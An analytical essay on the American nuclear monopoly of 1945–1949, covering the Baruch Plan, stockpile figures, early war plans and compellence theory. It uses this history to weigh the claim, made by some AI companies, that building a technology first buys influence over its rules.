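# The US nuclear monopoly, the Baruch Plan and the claim that building first buys influence over the rules

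## The claim that building first gives influence, and the events of 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it offered to end this monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

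People who worry about artificial intelligence have recently returned to this episode. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) looks for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies in the years 1944 to 1951. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" The episode also bears on a narrower claim, made by some AI companies on their own behalf, that whoever builds a dangerous technology first gets a say in the rules for it.

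The strongest version of the claim assumes that the technology is possible, that several parties know this, and that one of them will build it whatever the others do. Staying out therefore prevents nothing and leaves the technology to people who may care less about its dangers, so a responsible party should build it first. That party will then have something others want or fear, and can use it to obtain rules that nobody would have accepted from a party that stayed out.

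Truman made much of this argument in August 1945. In his *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, he promised to advise Congress on how atomic power could become a "forceful influence" for world peace. Three days later, in a radio address, which the history site Bunk carries, he said that the Americans had won the race against the Germans and that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world."

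Germany is an awkward example because its program was nowhere near producing the bomb the Americans feared. The Soviet Union did get a bomb, but partly because of what the Americans had done. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the bombing of Japan led the Soviet government to speed up its project, and Soviet spies had been taking information out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program. Someone may well have built the bomb even if the United States had not, but it is unclear how much sooner the Soviet Union got one because the United States went ahead.

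The claim is also only about influence over rules. A lead can have other benefits, such as helping a country win a war or deter an attack, and these don't require an international agreement.

### Five conditions

Several steps lie between building a technology first and shaping its rules, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The lead must be large and long enough. A lead is the time and capability by which one party is ahead of its nearest rival. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the body that enforces them takes more years to set up, so the holder needs enough of a lead to last through all of that.
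2. The lead must be usable as a threat or an offer. The rival has to believe that refusing will cost it something or that agreeing will bring it something. A weapon too terrible to use and too secret to share may do neither.
3. Its holder must be willing to trade part of it for rules. Few rivals will sign up to restrictions that bind only themselves. The leader has to put some of its own advantage on the table, and has to do it while the advantage still exists.
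4. The rival must prefer those rules to catching up. What a party gets if it refuses a deal is its outside option, and for the Soviet Union in 1946 the outside option was its own bomb.
5. The people who built the technology must have a say in how it is used. Physicists designed the bomb, but the US government owned it. A physicist who joined the project in order to influence what came afterwards was relying on officials to listen.

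Meeting all five conditions is difficult. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent, because some conflict with others. A leader who expects to stay ahead for decades sees little reason to bargain, while one who expects a rival to catch up next year has a strong reason to bargain but little to offer. Zaidi and Dafoe find the first attitude among American policymakers of the 1940s, many of whom counted on keeping the monopoly for years and worried too little about an arms race. A lead that frightens a rival may also make it want the weapon more.

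### Leverage, threats and international control

Leverage is the ability to get another party to accept terms it would otherwise refuse, by threat or by offer. The usual vocabulary for threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains it for military readers. Deterrence means using a threat to keep an opponent from doing something. Biddle's example is a householder who installs a burglar alarm and puts up a sign advertising it. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make an opponent do something or give something up. Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of a landlord who wants a tenant out and, instead of manhandling the family, turns off the water and electricity and waits.

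The landlord has a harder job than the householder, who can put up the sign and leave it there, because a burglar complies by doing nothing. The landlord has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side complies, so it must be pressure the landlord can also endure. Compellence needs a deadline, or the other side can put off complying forever. It also needs a clear statement of how much compliance is enough, since a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far.

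A threat also has to come with assurances, because it works only if the target believes that giving in will stop the punishment. Someone who retreats a mile at gunpoint will wonder whether a demand for a second will follow. Schelling points out that even libraries trying to get overdue books back have to offer forgiveness along with the fines. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That average covers very different disputes, so it is a reasonable starting point but doesn't settle any particular case.

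The distinction matters for the bomb because the Soviet Union was already working on one in 1945. Schelling observes that a threat meant to stop something already under way is much like compellence, since the target has to change course. Using the monopoly to make Stalin halt the Soviet program and admit foreign inspectors would have been compellence, while using it to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe would have been deterrence. A lead could work well for deterrence but badly for compellence.

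Leverage can come from supplies as well as weapons. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and would not leave. Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling argues that the threat worked because the French depended completely on those supplies and because cutting them off was not quite hostile enough to provoke a fight.

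The rules at stake were those of international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic weapons, materials and plants under binding international rules or ownership. Some proposals relied on inspectors, while others would have had an international body own the uranium mines and run the reactors. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that these proposals went well beyond what the United Nations charter required of its members, and that nobody was seriously proposing anything similar for other weapons.

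### From Hiroshima to the Soviet test

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9. Japan announced its surrender on August 15.

In November American, British and Canadian officials agreed to pursue international control through the United Nations. In December Secretary of State James Byrnes took the idea to a conference with the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised Byrnes by agreeing to a UN commission. But they insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Americans had wanted it to answer to the General Assembly, where most members leaned toward the United States.

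The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on January 24, 1946, with a seat for each member of the Security Council and one for Canada. The Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) directed the commission to make proposals for exchanging scientific information for peaceful purposes, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and protecting countries that complied from those that cheated.

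Meanwhile a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, was drafting a US proposal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, supplied most of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready in March. Truman then chose Baruch as negotiator, and Baruch toughened the scheme, chiefly by adding punishments that no country could veto. He presented the plan to the UNAEC on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal that reversed the order, banning the bomb first and adding enforcement measures afterwards.

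Neither side compromised over the next six months. On December 30 the UNAEC approved a report built on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (The Department of Energy dates the vote to December 31, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but a cable that the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening confirms that the UNAEC voted on December 30.) The report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and a control system without the Soviet Union would have left out the country that most worried the Americans. The Department of Energy judges that the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, although delegates went on debating it into 1948.

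On June 24, 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany. This was the first direct confrontation between Soviet and American armed forces. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949 without a war. Avey's chapter "The Soviet Union versus the United States", in *Tempting Fate*, attributes some of the Soviet restraint to the American nuclear monopoly, but acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin.

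The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. On September 9, the director of central intelligence told Truman about suspicious radioactivity over the northern Pacific, and Truman announced the test to the public two weeks later. In his statement (Truman Library, 1949), Truman said the government had always allowed for such a test. Burr (2019), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, notes that the test came one to four years sooner than government analysts had expected.

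### How much one case can show

A single case can seriously weaken a theory if the theory should easily have held there. In *Case Studies*, a survey of research methods in political science, Levy argues that a theory that fails under the most favorable conditions will probably fail in harder cases too, and names this reasoning after an inversion of Frank Sinatra's song about New York. Levy adds that one well-documented case can count heavily against any claim that some condition is sufficient for a result. The claim that whoever builds first will shape the rules treats building first as such a condition.

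The years of the monopoly should have favored the claim that building first gives influence. The United States had the only atomic bombs, whereas the leader in most technologies is ahead of rivals that have slightly worse versions. It also offered, through the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a rare moment when influential people inside the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

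The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been a sincere proposal. By the middle of 1946, though, in Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union was also hostile, closed to foreigners, and militarily dominant on the ground in Europe, so a defender of the claim can fairly reply that the same lead might have achieved more against a different rival. The failure is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a lead is enough by itself, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a lead helps.

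Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is to some extent a single observation (n=1), in which one large shock to the decision-makers could have produced a different ending. They mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. But they also judge the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. These two judgments are in a little tension, but both make the outcome a poor guide. If several conditions failed at once, we can't tell from the plan's failure alone which of them mattered.

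Zaidi and Dafoe's remedy is to look within the episode at what the decision-makers believed, what information reached them and how they responded to it. Political scientists call this process tracing, and Levy considers it especially well suited to studying decisions by individuals and small groups. For example, Secretary of State Byrnes started out as a hawk on the bomb but moved to a cooperative approach in late 1945, after realizing that the bomb was not helping in negotiations with the Soviets. His change of position is evidence about whether the lead was usable, and would be even if the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan a year later.

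Historians have had far less evidence of this sort from the Soviet side, so claims about what American officials wanted are better supported than claims about Stalin. Applying this history to AI requires further caution, because governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies build most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear capability brings little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, a lead in AI could give its holder more to bargain with than the Americans had in 1946, and also more reason to keep that lead.

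## How large the American lead was and how long it lasted

To gain influence over the rules, a country first needs a lead that is large enough and lasts long enough. In 1946, while the UNAEC argued over the Baruch Plan, the American stockpile grew from two bombs to nine. Most of the bombs that the United States had when its monopoly ended were built in 1948 and 1949, after the negotiations had failed.

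### The stockpile

The year-end totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The early bombs averaged about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The United States built 123 bombs in 1949. If it built them at a steady rate through the year, it had about 130 in its stockpile on the day of the Soviet test.

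Older publications give higher numbers. Norris, Cochran and Arkin put the stockpile at 700 by 1950, more than twice the official 299, but still described its early growth as slow. Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary released the official series in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, although the totals up to 1948 were already unclassified.

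*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes the technical causes of the slow start. The reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, were breaking down, and the process for extracting the plutonium was wasteful. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, ran very well, but the only bomb that used their product was the Hiroshima type, which fires one piece of uranium into another and releases very little of the energy in it. The Nagasaki type, which squeezes a core with explosives, is far more efficient, and in the spring of 1947 the commission's scientific advisers were still urging the commission to find a way to use uranium in such a bomb. Oppenheimer, summing up for the advisers, ranked reviving weapons work at Los Alamos first.

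### Bombs without crews

The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency under David Lilienthal, took over the bomb program from the Army in January 1947. On April 3 the commissioners went to the White House and gave Truman a short report on what they had found. They had left blank the number of bombs for which all the parts existed, and Lilienthal told him the number aloud. It was probably seven. Truman also learned from the report that nobody had assembled any of these bombs, that the civilian teams who used to do it had broken up, and that the military had not finished training its own.

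Hewlett and Duncan report that the shock showed on Truman's face. Lilienthal had just begun to explain what the commission wanted to do about the situation when an aide came in with news of a Senate vote on the commissioners' nominations, and the policy decisions were postponed.

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had material for just one or two. The Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. Two had been enough against Japan, which was already losing badly, but the Soviet Union had just won the largest land war in history. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) mentions a later estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred bombs. The stockpile did not reach that size until 1951.

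Aircraft that could carry the bomb were scarce too. An ordinary B-29 could not, so the Air Force had to rebuild the bomb bay and fit special wiring. It called the modified planes Silverplate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wendover's Atomic Secret* puts the total ever built at 65, and only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. In May 1946 the new Strategic Air Command had only one unit able to deliver atomic weapons, the 509th Composite Group in New Mexico, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The 509th had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

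The American negotiators of 1946 were backed by at most nine bombs, about two dozen aircraft and very few people who could assemble the bombs. In an emergency, the country could have fixed some of this quickly, for instance by calling back the civilians who had left, but it could not have made more plutonium quickly.

### What the war plans assumed

In May 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved Halfmoon, a plan for using the bombs if the Soviet army attacked. According to *JCS and National Policy*, the Joint Chiefs' official history, American and allied troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports, to leave by sea. Within fifteen days, bombers would start an atomic offensive from Britain, Okinawa and the Suez area. The Joint Chiefs knew that abandoning Western Europe was a major flaw, but they did not have the troops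 to do anything else. Admiral William Leahy, the senior officer among them, also questioned relying on the bomb alone, because nobody could be sure that a president would authorize its use.

The next plan, Trojan, came in January 1949 and listed industrial targets in 70 Soviet cities. Attacking them would take 133 bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The Joint Chiefs thought that the existing stockpile plus two months of production would be enough. According to declassified figures, however, the United States had 50 bombs at the start of 1949 and built about ten a month that year, so two months of production would have brought the total to only about 70. Either the planners expected wartime production to be much faster, or they were thinking of a war that began later in the year.

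Secretary of Defense James Forrestal doubted that bombing could win a war, and in October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets and, if so, what the bombs would do. The Joint Chiefs appointed a committee of six officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Air Force general Hubert Harmon, to answer the second question.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb in the Trojan plan would reach its target area. If so, the committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties in the 70 cities, which had 28 million people. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, though not permanently, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short. But the Soviet Union would not surrender, and its leaders would keep control of the population. Most Soviet citizens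 would see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreigners, and would fight harder. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East. It would weaken later, as fuel and equipment ran out, but the committee could not say when because it had little reliable information about Soviet stockpiles.

The committee's doubts are more believable because it saw the bomb's value and had a chairman from the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a finding that bombing would win. The committee called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, saw overriding advantages in using it early, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible.

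Forrestal put his other question to the Air Force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, answered that the offensive could go ahead as planned because Soviet radar and fighters were poor. Admiral Louis Denfeld of the Navy objected that Vandenberg was relying on assumptions, not known facts. Denfeld was hardly neutral, since the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money at the time. But the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served all the services, largely agreed with him in March 1949. It thought the Air Force's picture of Soviet air defenses was generally accurate, but warned that the evidence was thin and the real defenses might be stronger. If fewer bombs reached their targets than Harmon's committee had assumed, the damage would have been smaller.

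The Joint Chiefs ordered the last plan of the period, Offtackle, on April 26, 1949, mainly because Truman's budget would not pay for the forces in the earlier plans. The order was not a response to Harmon's findings, since his committee reported more than two weeks later. The Chiefs approved the plan in December, after the Soviet test. It provided for 292 atomic bombs in the first three months of a war, but the stockpile at the end of 1949 was 170. General Dwight Eisenhower, then acting as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked for a foothold on the continent if the Rhine could not be held. The planners thought they probably could not hold even a foothold north of the Pyrenees, and expected to return to Western Europe about two years after the war began, with an invasion on the scale of the Second World War.

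The nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than people usually assume. It could threaten the Soviet Union with terrible losses, more credibly in 1949 than in 1946. But it could not stop the Soviet army from taking Western Europe, and American planners did not expect the losses to make Moscow give in.

### Secrecy

A small stockpile can still be useful in bargaining if the other side thinks it is large. The American government kept the number of bombs extremely secret, which made a bluff possible. But the secrecy also kept Americans from knowing the number.

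Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, became chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw it in January 1949. That month he told an audience in Detroit that he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. In the same speech, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that Americans had never before hidden production figures on this scale in peacetime. He had not decided whether the figures should be published.

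Even some of the people who prepared for war were not told the timing or scale of a possible atomic attack. Harmon and colleagues quote an estimate of Soviet plans by the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose members complained that they lacked this information. They had therefore ignored the bomb when estimating how far the Soviet army would get.

An official who doesn't know how many bombs there are can't judge how hard to push. One who imagines hundreds may hold out for terms that a government with nine bombs can't enforce, and may see no hurry to compromise. It is harder to establish whether the Soviets overestimated the stockpile. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for them, passed on figures for how fast the American plants were making uranium and plutonium, so Soviet officials may have had a better idea of the stockpile's size than Senator McMahon did.

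### How long Americans expected to stay ahead

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944 that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty.

The United States had to make an offer almost at once if the first estimate was right, but could wait if the second was. Groves (1945) was inclined to keep the American lead, writing in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that this would make the country's future "much safer" and greatly improve the chances of peace.

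Military planners were still fairly relaxed about a Soviet bomb in 1948. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes Bushwacker, a plan for a hypothetical war in 1952, which assumed that the Soviet Union would have chemical and biological weapons but still no atomic bomb. Another plan, Halfmoon, was more cautious and assumed only that the Soviets would have no bomb in the fiscal year ending in June 1949. That assumption was correct, but the Soviets tested their first bomb two months after the fiscal year ended.

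### Uranium, the Smyth Report and spies

Groves was confident partly because of the supply of uranium ore. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy up uranium around the world. The best deposit anyone knew of was in the Belgian Congo, and the Belgian government agreed to sell its output to the two countries. By the end of 1945 Groves believed the trust had secured nearly all the high-grade ore the world was producing.

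Poorer uranium ore exists in many places, and a government that badly wants a bomb can afford to mine it at almost any cost. If uranium had been truly rare, the ore-buying program might have been the strongest part of the American position, since the United States could have sold or withheld something the Soviet Union could not get elsewhere. The Soviet Union had deposits in Central Asia and soon gained access to the mines of Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. In 1945 its scientists also found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which they later estimated had saved them about a year. The buying program probably did slow the Soviet project, because uranium was what it lacked most in the early years. But the Americans didn't have plenty of ore either. The report that Truman read in April 1947 listed a shortage of raw materials among the commission's problems.

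The United States found it harder to keep its knowledge to itself. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote that citizens in a democracy have to decide policy and can do so wisely only if they are informed, so he intended the report for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to everyone else. Soviet scientists and engineers could read it too, and the Soviet government had it translated and printed tens of thousands of copies.

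Smyth revealed which approaches had worked, but he gave away no bomb design and left out implosion, the squeezing method used in the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and had not known in advance whether reactors could make plutonium in quantity. A country starting in 1945 could learn from this that reactors could, and spend its money accordingly. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the most important fact, that a bomb was possible.

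Spies supplied what Smyth had left out. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The First Nuclear Weapons* recounts that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union very detailed information about the design of the first test device. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. It can't have saved much more, because the Soviets still had to mine the uranium, build a large reactor and extract the plutonium, which took up most of the time.

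### The Soviet test

After Hiroshima, Stalin decided to build the bomb quickly, and in June 1946 his government ordered the designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by January 1, 1948. They missed the deadline by twenty months, mostly because they lacked plutonium. The reactor that made it did not start until June 1948.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The test was far behind the Soviet schedule, but it came sooner than Washington expected. The latest American estimate, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), was less than two months old at the time.

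Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was about right. The United States did not present a plan until eleven months after its first test, and the UNAEC took another six months to vote on it. Even if the Soviet Union had voted yes that December, the new authority would have had only 32 months to hire its staff, survey the world's uranium and take over the plants before the date of the first Soviet test.

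## Whether the bomb could force concessions

Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, but adds that the bomb mattered even when nobody mentioned it. The monopoly years therefore can't show whether an open threat would have worked, only whether a country gets more of what it wants when everyone knows that it has the bomb and its rival doesn't. The bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force. But the Soviets conceded little in negotiations, and may have conceded less than they would have if the bomb had not existed.

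### The arithmetic of a threat

A government that receives a threat has to compare the cost of giving in with the cost of refusing, which depends on whether the other side means it. Ohnishi, in *Compellence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a target that considers how bad the threatened harm would be and how likely it is, and then picks the less bad option. In the simplest version, the target gives in if

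p × H > C

where p is the chance that the other side attacks after a refusal, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the cost of giving in.

Building more bombs raises H but does much less to raise p, which depends on how badly the threatening country wants its demand met and how much a war would hurt it.

Suppose a country has 13 bombs, as the United States did at the end of 1947, and does not want another war. The other numbers in this example are invented. Eight of the bombs would reach their targets and each would do 5 units of harm, so H is 40. The country makes three demands of a rival with a large army.

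| Demand | Cost of giving in (C) | Chance of attack after a refusal (p) | Expected harm from refusing (p × H) | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take your troops out of a neighboring country | 3 | 10% | 4 | Give in |
| Stop building your own bomb and admit inspectors | 20 | 10% | 4 | Refuse |
| Do not invade our allies | 20 | 80% | 32 | Give in |

The chance of attack is low for the first two demands because the country making them would have to start a war it doesn't want. It is much higher for the third because the rival would already have started one. The same 13 bombs are enough to protect allies and perhaps to win a small concession, but they can't stop the rival's bomb program, which the rival would give up only if it believed the chance of attack was above 50 percent.

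More bombs would strengthen the threat. With 130, roughly what the United States had when its monopoly ended, H would be 400, and a 5 percent chance of attack would be enough. This exaggerates the difference, since the United States would aim its first bombs at the most important cities and later ones would add less. Still, it suggests that American threats would have been least effective in 1946, when the UNAEC was negotiating.

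The formula also leaves out the assurances that a threat needs. If the rival sees a 5 percent chance of attack even after giving in, giving in reduces the risk by only 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2 units, so even the troop withdrawal, which loses the rival 3 units, is no longer worthwhile. The rival also stands to lose more by giving in if it expects further demands, and Stalin worried a great deal about that.

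### London, September 1945

The American, British, Soviet, French and Chinese foreign ministers met in London on September 11, 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, to begin work on the peace treaties. A week earlier, Stimson had written in his diary that Byrnes was counting on America's possession of the bomb to help him get through the meeting.

The ministers soon reached a deadlock. The United States and Britain would not recognize the pro-Soviet governments of Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union wanted a share in running occupied Japan and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in what is now Libya. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes the cables that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged during the meeting, often several times a day. On September 12 Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania. The next day he wrote that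 they should not fear ending the meeting without major decisions.

On the opening day Molotov agreed to let France and China join the discussion of all the treaties. Stalin rebuked him for it, and on September 22 Molotov announced that the ministers had to reverse the decision. Work on the treaties stopped. Molotov still hoped for a deal if the Americans gave way on either Japan or the Balkans. But Stalin told him on September 27 to show "absolute adamancy," even if the Americans offered concessions in exchange for Soviet ones. The meeting ended in early October without even a joint statement.

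It is less clear how much of this was about the bomb. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to reduce the bomb's value to the Americans, and Holloway believes Stalin feared that seeming weak would invite more pressure. But none of the London cables that Pechatnov quotes mentions the bomb, and Stalin would have wanted to control Romania and Bulgaria anyway. His best-known statement of the policy came after the meeting, in a cable of December 9. He told his colleagues that they would get nothing serious from the United States and Britain if they gave in to intimidation, and he called for "tenacity and steadfastness." He was complaining partly about Molotov's leniency toward foreign journalists, so he had more than the bomb in mind.

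Stalin had some reason to think the policy worked. Byrnes, who had gone to London expecting the bomb to help him, proposed another meeting, this time in Moscow and without France and China. There, three months after London, the Americans and British agreed to small changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments that opened the way to recognizing them. The Soviets also made concessions, including agreeing to create the UNAEC, but Pechatnov reports that the Kremlin thought it had gained more than it gave up.

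The Soviets also played down the bomb in public. In September 1946 Stalin told an interviewer that atomic bombs scared only people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In private he called the bomb a powerful thing. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* interprets the public dismissals as an attempt to discourage American threats. The Americans could not tell from Soviet behavior how frightened Stalin was, so they did not know how hard to push.

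### Iran in 1946 and other Soviet retreats

The Soviet Union backed down several times in the first year after the war. In August 1945 Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. By August 27 the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and planes to go near Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. A year later the Soviet government asked Turkey to revise the treaty governing the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Turkey refused, with American and British support, and the Soviets dropped the request.

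In these cases the Soviet Union dropped demands but didn't give up anything it already held. Iran is a better test because Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war. They were supposed to leave by March 2, 1946, but stayed. Iran turned to the United States for support and complained to the United Nations, and the troops were gone by May.

Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but nobody has found one, and the State Department said in 1952 that it had no record of it. Stalin had other reasons to leave Iran. In early April the Iranian prime minister had agreed to a joint oil company with the Soviet Union, subject to approval by parliament, so Stalin could believe he was getting something in return. He also wrote to the leader of the Soviet-backed government in Iranian Azerbaijan that Soviet troops in Iran gave the British and Americans an excuse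 to keep troops in other countries. His silence about the bomb in that letter proves little, since he would hardly have told a client that he was afraid of it, but the simplest explanation for the withdrawal doesn't involve the bomb.

The Iranian parliament rejected the oil agreement in 1947, and Stalin still did not send the troops back. That is better evidence that something was restraining him. The bomb may have been part of it, but if so, it deterred him from acting rather than compelling him to make a concession.

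### The bombers sent during the Berlin blockade

In 1948 the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, tried to force concessions by blockading Berlin. The United States, Britain and France had introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany and were preparing to turn those zones into a new state, and Stalin wanted them to stop. Cutting off Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, put pressure on them without requiring the Soviet army to cross into Western territory. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, even though the Soviets could have waited for their own bomb, which was already being developed.

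On July 15, 1948, three weeks into the Berlin blockade, the United States announced that it was sending 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy during these years. The United States meant to signal that it would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if it had to, but the planes had not been modified to carry them, and the Soviets probably knew that. The blockade lasted another ten months.

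Soviet leaders probably learned little from the bombers, since they already expected the United States to use atomic weapons in a war. On June 30, before any of the planes arrived, they approved new antiaircraft forces, chiefly for Moscow.

The mildness of the blockade is better evidence that the bomb mattered. Soviet forces did not jam the radar that guided the airlift, and Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the center that managed the air routes into the city. Food and coal kept crossing from the Soviet zone. American intelligence officers estimated in October 1948 that this trade still met most of western Berlin's needs. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Stalin kept the dispute small so that the Americans would have no reason to use the bomb. Some of the restraint had other causes, such as the economic value of the trade and the difficulty of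 sealing off half a city. Stalin also had good reason to avoid another large war, even one without atomic bombs.

In May 1949 the Soviets lifted the blockade in exchange for a meeting of foreign ministers, where they acknowledged the Western powers' right of access to Berlin. They had failed to prevent the creation of the new German state. The Americans won this victory mainly by flying in food and coal. The bomb probably helped by discouraging Stalin from shooting down the planes.

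Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the UNAEC, recalled much later that the General Staff had worried about what the Americans could do to Soviet cities once they had 10 or 15 bombs, about as many as they had in 1947. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because a compromise might look like giving in to a threat. The caution helped protect Berlin and Western Europe, but the reluctance to compromise made it harder to get Stalin to sign a treaty.

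### What the statistics can show

To test whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Countries with nuclear weapons made 50 of these threats and got their way in 10, or 20 percent. Countries without them succeeded about 32 percent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear threat is hard to believe because the country making it usually has less at stake than its survival, can often get what it wants with ordinary forces, and would face severe political consequences for using the bomb. They don't conclude that nuclear weapons make threats weaker.

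Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable result by looking at crises instead of threats. He examined 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. This is weak evidence about 1946, when the Soviet Union had none. A study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal is more relevant. They examined 79 pairs in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed country, and found that a country with nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail over an opponent without them. But they count a country as prevailing even if its opponent only backs down from a demand, so a country can win a crisis like Berlin without getting anything it didn't have before.

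Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that few of the cases on either side contain a nuclear threat. They found one in only 6 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 threats, 17 percent of Kroenig's cases and 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's. Their own list, which required both a demand for a change and an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, has ten threats between 1945 and 2002. Three plausibly succeeded: the US threats to make Japan surrender in 1945 and to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet threat to bring China back to border talks in 1969.

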